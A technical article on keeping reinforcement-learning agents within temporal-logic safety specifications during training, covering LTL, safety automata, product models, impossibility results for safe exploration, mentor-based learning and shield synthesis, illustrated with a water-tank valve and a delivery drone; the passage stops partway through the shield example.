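# Keeping temporal-logic safety specifications satisfied while an agent is still learning

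## Safety specifications and what it means to keep them while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes the new situation and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it works out a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions to get as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, driving and healthcare.

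An agent that does not yet know what its actions do has to try some of them to find out, and on a real machine a bad trial can break something. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem, and one line of work in the field comes from formal verification, the mathematical checking of hardware and software designs. Researchers in this line of work write the safety requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events follow one another in time, and they want the agent to satisfy the formula from its first action on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) says that an agent learns safely only if it satisfies the specification throughout training as well as afterwards, however slowly the learning converges.

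### Environments, labels and formulas

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the environment's possible states, the actions available to the agent, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given a state and action) and a reward function. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind pushes it into cell 5B, where there is a building. In most reinforcement learning, the agent does not know these probabilities at the start, so it has to explore. It usually does this in episodes, each of which runs from a starting state until the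 task ends or time runs out.

Each state has a set of labels, which are the basic facts that hold there, such as "collision" or "valve open". A run through the environment produces a sequence of these label sets, called its trace. Formulas describe only traces and do not involve reward.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the usual choice, adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
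- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

U is stricter than the everyday word "until", since φ U ψ is false if ψ never comes, even when φ holds forever. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) takes only X and U as basic and derives the others, defining F φ as "true until φ" and G φ as "not eventually not φ". The operators can be nested, so G(r ∨ X g), for instance, holds on a trace if at every position r holds or g holds one step later.

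### Violations that show after finitely many steps

Safety specifications are much easier to enforce on a learner than other temporal-logic formulas. A finite trace is a bad prefix of a formula if no continuation of it satisfies the formula, and a safety specification is a formula for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. The simplest example is "never collide", where the trace up to the moment of the crash is a bad prefix. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider gave the definition its modern form and stressed that the bad event cannot be remedied and happens at an identifiable point. A learner's supervisor needs both properties so that it can intervene before a violation and count any that occur.

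By contrast, "the drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one that no finite run can violate. However aimlessly the drone has flown so far, it might still arrive. A log of a training run is finite, so it can never show that the property was violated or which action violated it. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues give the example "reach the target within 30 minutes", which is violated once 30 minutes pass without the drone arriving.

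Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "φ until ψ" requires that φ not fail before ψ holds (safety) and that ψ eventually hold (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way, so a designer can often enforce the safety part and leave the rest to the learner. A supervisor can stop a drone from draining its battery on the way to its destination, for instance, even though it cannot make the drone arrive.

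*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) cites a quick test for recognising safety formulas. A formula is a safety formula if negations appear only directly in front of basic facts and the only temporal operators are "always" and "next".

### From a valve rule to an automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as their running example. Frequent switching wears out its inflow valve, so alongside limits on the water level they impose this rule: once closed after being open, the valve stays closed for two more steps. In LTL the rule reads

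G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

The part before the arrow describes a closing, which means "open" now and "closed" at the next step. The part after the arrow requires "closed" at the two steps after that, and G applies the whole condition at every point of the run. The formula passes the test above once we rewrite the arrow using "not" and "or".

Checking the rule while the tank runs does not require the whole history. All that matters is the valve's last setting and how many more closed steps it still owes. That leaves four situations, plus a fifth for when somebody has broken the rule:

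| Current state | What it records | If the valve is open next | If the valve is closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free (the start) | Closed, or not yet used; owes nothing | Open | Free |
| Open | Last setting was open | Open | Owes two |
| Owes two | Has just closed | Error | Owes one |
| Owes one | Closed for two steps | Error | Free |
| Error | Rule broken | Error | Error |

This is a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the events of a run one at a time and enters an error state once the run has broken the specification. On the trace open, closed, closed, open, the machine goes from Free to Open, to Owes two, to Owes one, and then to Error. Those four events form a bad prefix, and since no arrow leads out of Error, no later events can undo the violation. One more closed step before reopening would have returned the machine to Free.

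Papers differ on which states of the same automaton they call accepting, which can confuse a reader who moves between them. Alshiekh and colleagues call the safe states accepting, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the automaton accept the bad prefixes, so that an accepting state means a violation.

Software can do this translation for any LTL safety formula, but Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton recognising every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For natural formulas, they avoid this blow-up by using an automaton that recognises at least one bad prefix of each violating run. Such an automaton may detect a violation late. One of their examples, for "always p", reacts a step after p has failed, so blocking the offending action requires looking further ahead. Deadlines also add states. In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli train an agent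 on the Atari submarine game Seaquest under the rule that it must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton for that one rule has 31 states.

### The product model

If the MDP's state contains only the water level and the current valve setting, it doesn't hold enough information to check the valve rule. Two runs can both reach "level 50, closed", one having shut the valve a moment ago and the other ten steps ago. Opening the valve now would violate the rule in the first run but not in the second, and a policy that depends only on the state cannot distinguish them.

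The remedy is to let the automaton run alongside the environment and to treat the pair as a single state. If *s* is the environment's state and *q* the automaton's, the product model has states (*s*, *q*). When the agent takes action *a*, the environment moves to *s′* with its usual probability, the automaton reads the labels of *s′*, and it moves to whatever state *q′* its table prescribes:

P((*s*, *q*), *a*, (*s′*, *q′*)) = P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) if *q′* is the automaton's next state after reading the labels of *s′*, and 0 otherwise.

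"Level 50, closed" now comes in three safe versions: owing two steps, owing one, and free. A policy on the product can treat them differently. Every pair whose second half is Error counts as an error state, and for any policy

probability of satisfying the formula = 1 − probability of ever reaching an error state.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove this equation for their setting, provided the run starts from the pair in which the automaton has already read the first state's labels. The requirement about whole histories is now a requirement to stay out of certain states. Given the transition probabilities, standard algorithms compute the risk in time polynomial in the size of the product. The product can have as many states as the environment's state count multiplied by the automaton's, so the 31-state automaton for the deadline can make a model 31 times larger.

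### How much "safe" promises

Staying out of the error states can still mean several things, depending on how reliably the agent must do it and from what moment.

The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy and allows any number of violations before then. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort algorithms by whether safety holds during training or only after convergence. The most popular formulation in their survey bounds the expected total of some safety cost. They list eighteen methods for it that learn by interacting with the environment, and mark only one, DOPE, as safe during training. Temporal-logic methods divide in the same way. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) cites earlier work that shapes the reward so that the agent ends up with a policy that satisfies the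 specification, but does not enforce the specification during training. The same algorithm can give different guarantees depending on its model of the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli's method is safe from the start if it has the exact transition probabilities, after enough visits to every state and action if it estimates them, and only at convergence if it uses no model.

A bound on the number of violations also covers the training period, but a bound that holds on average is much weaker than one that holds every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left as often as it likes before going right, collecting one unit of reward and one of damage each time it goes left. If damage can never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If damage only has to average five units or less, the best policy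 goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Mean damage is still five units, but about a third of episodes exceed that and one in six has no damage.

For a safety specification, the expected number of violations and the probability of a violation are closely related. If the episode stops at the first violation, it contains at most one, so the expected number per episode equals the probability of a violation. If an episode can contain several unsafe visits, their expected number is at least as large as the probability that any occurs, so a small enough bound on the expected number also bounds the probability. A small probability does not guarantee a small expected number, however. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about its own conversion from cumulative cost to probability, noting that the cost constraint is sufficient for the probabilistic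 one but not equivalent to it.

The most common probabilistic guarantee applies to each episode separately. For example, an agent starting from the initial state might be guaranteed to satisfy the specification with probability at least 99%. Violations can still accumulate over many training episodes. If each episode carries a 1% risk regardless of what happened before, the probability of completing 1,000 episodes without a violation is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The expected number of violations over those episodes is ten, and the probability of at least one exceeds one half by episode 69. A learner may do better than its guarantee, but the guarantee allows this many violations.

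Guaranteeing safety with 99% probability over the whole of training requires a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per episode. Risk accumulates within an episode in the same way, so a risk of 0.1% per step becomes 9.5% over 100 steps. A risk threshold is therefore nearly meaningless unless it is specified per step, per episode or for the whole of training.

When a method learns its model from data, its safety guarantee involves a second probability, the confidence that the model is correct. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues guarantee their per-episode threshold with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% covers the case where the estimated bounds miss the true transition probabilities, so it applies once to the model rather than separately to each episode. If the bounds contain the true probabilities, the threshold holds in every episode; otherwise, it may fail in all of them.

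Some work makes the stricter demand that safety hold almost surely, that is, with probability one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems in which the agent must meet its constraints almost surely even during training. In a finite model, satisfying a safety specification almost surely is equivalent to having no possible run that violates it. Any violating run has a finite bad prefix, and every finite sequence of steps that can occur has positive probability, so a single possible violation would bring the probability of safety below one.

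In practice, the two guarantees differ in which runs they count as possible. An almost-sure guarantee refers to one MDP with its particular transitions. Alshiekh and colleagues instead guarantee safety on every run that an abstraction allows. An abstraction is a simplified model that includes all the real behaviour that matters for safety and perhaps some that never occurs. Könighofer and colleagues describe this approach as treating the environment as an adversary and ignoring how likely its moves are. These are the only two kinds of guarantee that do not weaken as episodes accumulate, but the second is only as reliable as the abstraction it uses.

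### Counting violations from the first episode

A violation of a safety specification happens at a definite moment, so experimenters can count violations. To test a guarantee during learning, they have to count from the first episode. In an experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone learned to deliver packages while a second drone tried to collide with it. One version of the learner had only a penalty for collisions; the other had a shield, a component that blocks any action that, according to the model, could lead to a violation. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about the same reward as the shielded one, so comparing only the finished policies would have shown little difference. But the unshielded learner accumulated violations during training, while the shielded one had none.

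Papers do not always report that total first. The main tabular results of Goodall and Belardinelli average the final 100 episodes of training over ten random seeds, and earlier results appear only in the learning curves in the appendix. Averages over the whole of training can hide short periods of frequent violations. If an agent violates its specification in ten of its first 20 episodes and never again, its cumulative rate after 1,000 episodes is 1%, but a rolling rate over 20 episodes would have shown 50% at the start. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots both rates, and its rolling curve shows bursts of violations whenever the agent meets unfamiliar conditions.

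Reducing violations during training does not guarantee that the agent keeps the specification. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a version of the learner that looks one step ahead for danger incurred about 13% fewer violations during training, so most still occurred. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts this and treats few violations in training as a separate goal from the safety of the final policy. It warns that the two goals can conflict, because an agent that explores too cautiously may never discover a route that is both faster and safer.

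A run of episodes without violations only puts an upper bound on a policy's violation rate. If a fixed policy violates its specification with probability *p* per episode, it completes *n* independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound, which is roughly 3/*n*. About 300 clean episodes therefore support a bound of 1% per episode. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured satisfaction on 15 evaluation episodes. Even if all 15 were clean, a violation rate of 18% could not be ruled out at the same confidence level. The evaluation therefore adds little support to their safety claim, which follows from a theorem about the learned model.

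Safety is harder to establish by testing for the whole of training, because the policy keeps changing and the natural unit of observation is a complete training run. The drone experiment averaged its results over five runs. On statistics alone, five runs without a violation cannot rule out a 45% chance of a violation in the next one. Certifying the 1-in-100,000 risk per episode by testing would take about 300,000 episodes without a violation, 300 times as many as the training itself.

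## Why a specification alone cannot keep a learner safe

A safety specification defines which runs are safe, but not which actions lead to them. The automaton for the valve rule reads "open" or "closed" only after the valve has moved. An operator who knows the rule but faces two unmarked levers has to guess which one opens the valve. An agent that has only the specification has to guess in the same way when it takes its first action.

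### Buttons that look alike

Suppose an agent faces *n* buttons that look the same. Pressing a harmful button sounds an alarm, and the specification G ¬alarm requires that the alarm never sound. If exactly one button is harmful, there are *n* possible worlds, one for each place the harmful button could be. The agent's history is identical in all of them until the first press, so whatever method it uses, even a random one, the probabilities with which it picks its first button cannot depend on which world it is in.

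The agent's first press is button *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. If the agent is certain to press a button eventually, these probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/*n* or more. In the world where that button is the harmful one, the agent breaks the rule on its first press with probability at least 1/*n*. Picking uniformly at random gives exactly 1/*n* in every world, which is the lowest worst-case probability such an agent can achieve.

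If all the buttons but one are harmful and only button *j* is safe, the first press breaks the rule with probability 1 − *p*ⱼ. Some *p*ⱼ is at most 1/*n*, so in at least one such world the agent fails with probability at least (*n* − 1)/*n*. With ten buttons, the worst-case risk is therefore at least 10% when one button is harmful and at least 90% when all but one are. A risk threshold of 1% per episode cannot be met in the first case with fewer than 100 buttons, and cannot be met at all in the second.

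The gap between the two bounds comes entirely from the assumption that exactly one button is harmful. The agent cannot have learned this from buttons it has never pressed, so somebody must have told it. This is fairly strong prior knowledge. If the agent cannot rule out that every button is harmful, then in one possible world every press breaks the rule.

An agent takes less risk if it sticks to the first safe button it finds. But if the buttons give different rewards and the agent needs to learn which ones it may use, it has to keep trying new ones. When exactly one button is harmful, the agent avoids the alarm only if that button is the last one left untried. At least one of the *n* buttons has a probability of at most 1/*n* of being left until last. If that button is the harmful one, the agent sets off the alarm with probability at least (*n* − 1)/*n*. An agent that has to find every danger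 by experience breaks the rule at least once for each danger it cannot infer from other evidence.

The agent could also press nothing. If *q* is the probability that it ever presses a button, the two first-press bounds shrink to *q*/*n* and *q*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which are both zero when *q* = 0. But pressing nothing works only if the agent knows that waiting is safe. For a drone in the air or a tank filling with water, doing nothing is another action with unknown effects. Even where waiting is safe, it produces the same observations in every world, so the agent learns nothing by waiting.

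To be certain of keeping the rule, the agent therefore needs an action at every step that is safe in every environment consistent with its history. A safe action must also never lead to a situation where no safe action remains. The specification alone cannot determine which actions meet these conditions.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an even smaller example, called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. If it avoids an untried action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries the action, it may be left with low reward forever. The paper groups the ways around this problem into three: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for help.

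Most learning theory assumes that the agent is reset to its starting state at regular intervals, or that it can get from any state to any other. Neither assumption helps with a safety specification, because recovering from a violation doesn't undo it. If a drone crashes, the crash still counts as a violation even if a reset puts the drone back on its pad for the next episode.

### Bandits and constrained MDPs

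Learning theorists have proved more general versions of the argument, mostly for agents that must collect high reward as well as stay safe. They measure performance by regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short of the best safe policy. Regret is sublinear if the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero over time. If an agent never presses a button that is safe and rewarding, its regret grows in proportion to time, so requiring sublinear regret rules out staying safe by doing nothing.

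Much of this work concerns bandits, which are decision problems without states. In each round, the agent picks one of several options and sees a random reward and, in the constrained version, a random cost. Most of the rest concerns constrained MDPs, where the agent moves through states and must keep the expected total cost of an episode below a threshold.

The basic negative result comes from *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022), which studies an agent that repeatedly plays through a tree of decisions. As *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) reports it, no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with safety in every round without further assumptions, even with high probability and even in simple bandits. Bernasconi and colleagues also showed that, in their setting,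 it is enough to assume a known strategy that keeps the cost strictly below the threshold.

An example with two options shows why an agent can't guarantee that it will satisfy a constraint in the first round. Suppose one option has cost 1 and the other has cost 0, the agent doesn't know which is which, and the expected cost must be at most 1/4. However the agent randomizes, it chooses one of the options with probability at least 1/2. If that option is the one with cost 1, the expected cost is at least 1/2, which violates the constraint. If the threshold were 1/2, the agent could satisfy it by flipping a fair coin, whichever option had cost 1. But a coin flip wouldn't work for an agent that must never trigger the alarm, because it would trigger it half the time.

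*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for a learner that starts with a policy known to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost *c*₀ is below the threshold τ. The algorithm first runs only this policy to collect data. For each policy, it computes a padded cost, which is the estimated cost plus a margin for uncertainty. Once the known policy's padded cost falls below the midpoint between *c*₀ and τ, the algorithm considers every policy whose padded cost is at most τ and runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, every policy it runs meets the threshold from the first episode on, and regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The regret bound also contains the factor 1/(τ − *c*₀), so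 the bound is weaker when the known policy's expected cost is closer to the threshold.

Stradi and colleagues use that room more directly, with an algorithm that randomises between the known policy and a more ambitious one. Suppose the probability of breaking the rule in an episode must not exceed 0.10, and the known policy breaks it with probability 0.02. The more ambitious policy might break the rule every time. If the agent runs it with probability λ, the overall probability of breaking the rule is at most 0.02(1 − λ) + λ, which stays within 0.10 as long as λ is no more than about 8%.

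Since the constraint limits only the expected cost, the agent in this example may break the rule in one episode out of ten for as long as it runs, and this still counts as zero violations under the theorem. Setting the threshold to zero does not guarantee that the rule always holds. The theorem assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the threshold, which is impossible at zero because costs cannot be negative. For a rule that allows no violations, the agent needs a policy that it knows never breaks the rule, and another source of information about everything that policy does not do.

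Newer work still assumes a known strictly safe strategy. In *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) call this assumption necessary because the agent has no information in the first rounds from which to pick a safe strategy. Stradi and colleagues defend it as realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. That is plausible for a bidder in an online auction but much less so for the drone.

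### When safe actions teach nothing

The closest formal counterpart to a temporal-logic rule is a constraint that applies at every step. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, give each transition a safety value that must never exceed a limit. They count an action as unsafe if it has any chance of causing a transition over the limit. Their algorithm stays safe at every step with sublinear regret, but it needs two pieces of knowledge, one of which is a set of states and actions where the agent can begin safely and that no possible transition leaves. Without this set, they note, the agent cannot avoid unsafe states in the first episode.

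The other is the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each action but not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues argue that both missing and extra states in this list cause problems. If the list omits an unsafe state that an action can reach, the agent will eventually enter that state. If it includes an unsafe state that the action never reaches, the agent will never take that action, even though it may be the best one.

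A temporal-logic rule fits this scheme on the product model, where the forbidden transitions are those that enter an error state. The agent's way of learning is harder to carry over. Shi and colleagues assume that each safety value is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent gets a noisy reading of it after each step. Readings from safe transitions therefore help the agent estimate the weights, and so the values of transitions it has never tried. A label such as "collision" is either present or absent, so an agent that keeps the rule gets the same reading every time and cannot learn from it how close it came to breaking the rule.

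Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, take as given that learning without violations requires an initial set of safe actions, and show that having one may not be enough. Their setting has no states. An action is a vector *a*, and it is safe if an unknown function of *a* is at most zero. Suppose the function is *f* · *a*, where *f* can be any vector of length at most 1, and the only action known to be safe is *a* = 0. Since *f* · 0 = 0 for every *f*, playing this action returns only noise. However many times the agent plays it, it cannot rule out any candidate for *f*, so it can never safely play anything else.

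If the rule is instead *f* · *a* ≤ *b* for a known positive *b*, and the agent starts with all the actions of length at most *b*, it can play short actions in any direction, estimate *f* from the noisy readings, and lengthen its actions as the estimate improves. Sridharan and Yoo obtain regret in this setting that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

They also state the obstacle in general form. Suppose the agent knows the constraint function exactly on a set of safe actions. If every action outside the set is unsafe under some constraint function consistent with this knowledge, the set cannot grow. If the best action in the set is also worse by at least *c* than the best safe action overall, any algorithm that never breaks the constraint has regret of at least *c* in every round. The agent waiting in front of the buttons is an example, where the set contains only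 "wait".

The negative results apply almost directly to temporal-logic rules, since a bandit is an MDP with one state and "the alarm never sounds" is a temporal-logic formula. The positive results take more care to apply because they assume both a safe place to start and some structure that lets the learner use experience in safe places as evidence about other places. A designer who works with labels has to supply that structure in another form.

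### Agents that try everything

The button argument gives a lower bound on the risk of one press. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied what happens to an agent that keeps exploring indefinitely. They allow any environment with computable probabilities, without assuming resets or a finite set of states. They consider strongly asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in every such environment the value of the agent's policy converges, with probability one, to the best value attainable from wherever the agent then is. Value is a weighted average of future rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. Strong asymptotic optimality is quite a modest requirement, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it as long as it does the best it can from there.

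They prove that, for any given event, such an agent will with probability one either cause it or lose access to it. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, over a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the agent has tried a manoeuvre nine times, say opening a valve at full pressure, and never tries it again although the opportunity keeps arising. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth attempt, and from then on gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history is the same in both, so it never makes the tenth attempt in the second environment either. The best attainable value there is 1 at every opportunity, and the agent keeps getting less. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there,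 which contradicts the assumption. So the agent has to try the manoeuvre infinitely often. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance of avoiding it in *N* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*N*. For ε = 1/1,000, this bound is about 0.005% after ten thousand attempts.

For the step "keeps settling for less", Cohen and colleagues need their No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. If the agent were already getting nearly the maximum reward permanently, an imagined paradise would offer it almost nothing more, and it could stop exploring. The assumption is mild because it still allows maximal rewards infinitely often, just not for nearly all of the future the agent cares about. The existing asymptotically optimal agents they review try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

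Cohen and colleagues mainly consider the agent's own destruction, and they call an agent that can no longer reach that event "incapacitated". The theorem covers any event, including the safety automaton entering its error state. For a safety rule, however, losing access to the error state may be welcome. For example, a robot that has shut itself in a room with nothing breakable can't break anything more. A shield deliberately produces this outcome by blocking harmful actions before the learner first attempts them.

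The theorem gives no time by which the event must happen, and it applies only to agents that have to do well in every computable environment. An agent that knows enough to rule out a paradise after the tenth attempt has no reason to make that attempt. The result is therefore weak evidence about any particular robot with a sensible model of its surroundings, but it is strong evidence that a learner can't start from nothing, eventually master any environment, and stay safe on the way.

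### Accepting violations, adding knowledge or settling for less

One option is to let the agent break the rule sometimes. Sridharan and Yoo prove that much of the difficulty disappears if the agent only has to keep the running total of the constraint values growing more slowly than the number of rounds. The agent can then try actions that might be safe and learn from those that turn out to be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) also allows violations but aims to keep them few. It needs no known safe actions and assumes only that the unknown cost functions are regular enough to learn.

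If a strictly safe policy exists but the agent does not know one, Liu and colleagues can keep the total excess cost below a constant, however many episodes follow. Their total lets episodes under the cost limit offset episodes over it, which makes little sense for crashes. Stradi and colleagues count only the excesses and still get a constant. Their algorithm uses a limited number of episodes to find a strictly safe policy, then proceeds as if it had known that policy from the start. It violates the limit while it searches, which is reasonable in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a road.

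The designer can instead tell the agent which actions are safe, provided that this information stays true. In *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) consider constraints that drift over time. They assume that the agent has a known safe starting point, because otherwise its first action might be unsafe, and that the constraint function changes by at most δ from one round to the next. An action that satisfied the last constraint with a margin of δ must then satisfy the next one. Without a limit on the drift, an action that was safe in one round could violate the constraint in the next, and the agent would again not know which actions are safe.

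An agent can also stop exploring before it finds the best action. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities for the possible environments and updates them as it learns. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. At the start, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. After a failed try at step 100, the agent puts the probability that action 1 will never give a reward at 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries action 1 again, even though the reward may begin at the next step.

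The theorem does not apply to this agent because the agent gives up optimality. It can stay wrong forever, so it does not need to try everything. It still explored at the start, because its initial probabilities made exploring look worthwhile. If action 1 had carried a danger to which those probabilities gave little weight, the agent would have tried the action anyway. Whether the first few tries are safe therefore still depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

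### Asking someone who knows the dangers

The last approach is to give the agent a mentor, usually a person, whom it can ask what to do. Asking at every step is safe if the mentor's advice is safe, but the agent then never becomes independent. The interesting case is an agent that asks less and less often.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model an agent whose every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities over all rounds. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from a mentor, who shows it the right action for the current input when asked. They prove that if the rate of requests falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even if the mentor never errs.

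The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. A separate coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section, so an answer in one gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, the construction can give the average wrong action a risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks only a few hundred times has to guess in nearly all of them and guesses wrong in about half, so its chance of survival is below 1 in 100,000.

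Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The second is that advice transfers between situations. If the mentor recommended an action in one situation, the extra risk of taking it in another is at most a constant times the distance between the two. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, but before it acts it checks how far the present situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor recommended the same action. It asks the mentor if the distance is too large, and always asks on the first step because it has no earlier advice to compare with. As the planned number of rounds grows, both the rate of requests for advice and the total extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero.

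In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to MDPs with irreversible moves, where the agent's reward per step also approaches the mentor's. The number of requests over *T* steps grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 requests for *n* = 1 and more than 530,000 for *n* = 10. The agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

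All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, but it must choose a safe action in any situation the agent asks about, including situations it would never have got into by itself. If the mentor always acts safely and has some chance of picking the best action, the agent can approach optimal reward in environments with finitely many states, according to Plaut and colleagues' summary of a 2019 paper by Kosoy. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, so in the button example it would press only the buttons that the mentor had already pressed.

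A mentor needs less knowledge to act in an agent's place than to veto its dangerous actions, because a veto requires recognising the danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out some complicated and disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, without being able to tell that it is disastrous. Their agent, Mentee, therefore explores by handing control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. That probability tends to zero, and Mentee's performance in the end at least matches the mentor's. In a grid world with permanent traps, where the mentor knew the traps and otherwise moved at random, Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps. It earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues claim safety only for the exploration,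 and Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself when it acts on its own.

Temporal-logic rules make it harder to transfer advice between similar situations. In the water tank, a mentor may open the valve when the rule no longer requires it to stay closed. Following that advice at the same water level breaks the rule if the valve must stay closed for two more steps. The agent therefore has to measure similarity on the product model, which tracks the remaining closed steps as well as the water level.

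## Blocking actions with a cautious model of the environment

If a designer knows how fast water can flow into the tank, a program can use the flow rates and the rule to work out when opening the valve is dangerous, without a mentor and before the agent takes its first action. Shield synthesis, which Alshiekh and colleagues set out for reinforcement learning in 2017, does this by computing a shield from a safety automaton and an abstraction of the environment. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still keep the specification afterwards, whatever the environment does within the abstraction.

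The abstraction can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. In the tank example, the agent has to learn to save energy, and nobody knows beforehand how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Computing the shield requires only bounds on how fast the level can rise and fall.

### The game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues write the abstraction as an automaton too. It reads the agent's actions and the labels of the environment's states, and it enters an error state of its own when it reads something the designer has ruled out, such as the level jumping by ten litres in a second. The abstraction is correct if the real environment can never put it in that state. The abstraction can have finitely many states even when the environment has infinitely many.

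A program then builds the product of the safety automaton and the abstraction and treats each product state as a position in a game. In every round, the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state while the environment has behaved as the abstraction allows.

The program solves the game by working backwards from the violations. It marks the error states as losing, then adds every state where, whichever available action the agent takes, the environment has a response that leads to a losing state. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region, from which some strategy avoids a violation whatever the environment does within the abstraction. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

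The delivery drone example shows how cautious this is. The game ignores the wind's probabilities and treats the wind as an opponent that can choose any possible outcome. In the part of the map shown, flying north or east from cell 4A can end in a building, so 4A is a losing state however rarely the wind blows.

The winning region determines the shield. In each winning state, the shield allows an action if every possible response from the environment leads to another winning state, and blocks it otherwise.

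### The water tank in full

The tank holds 100 litres, and its level must stay above 0 and below 100. Inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed. Outflow is always between 0 and 1 litres per second. The automaton in the first section covered only the valve closing. The full specification also requires the valve to stay open for two more steps after it opens, so every setting lasts at least three one-second steps.

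The valve is open or closed, and in each case it can switch now, must wait one more step or must wait two, which makes six situations. Alshiekh and colleagues divide the level into 100 one-litre bands, so their game has 6 × 100 states, plus one merged state for violations and one for behaviour outside the abstraction, for a total of 602.

The arithmetic is easier in whole litres, with levels 1 to 99 counting as safe. With the valve open, the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres per step. With the valve closed, it changes by between −1 and 0. Working backwards takes three rounds:

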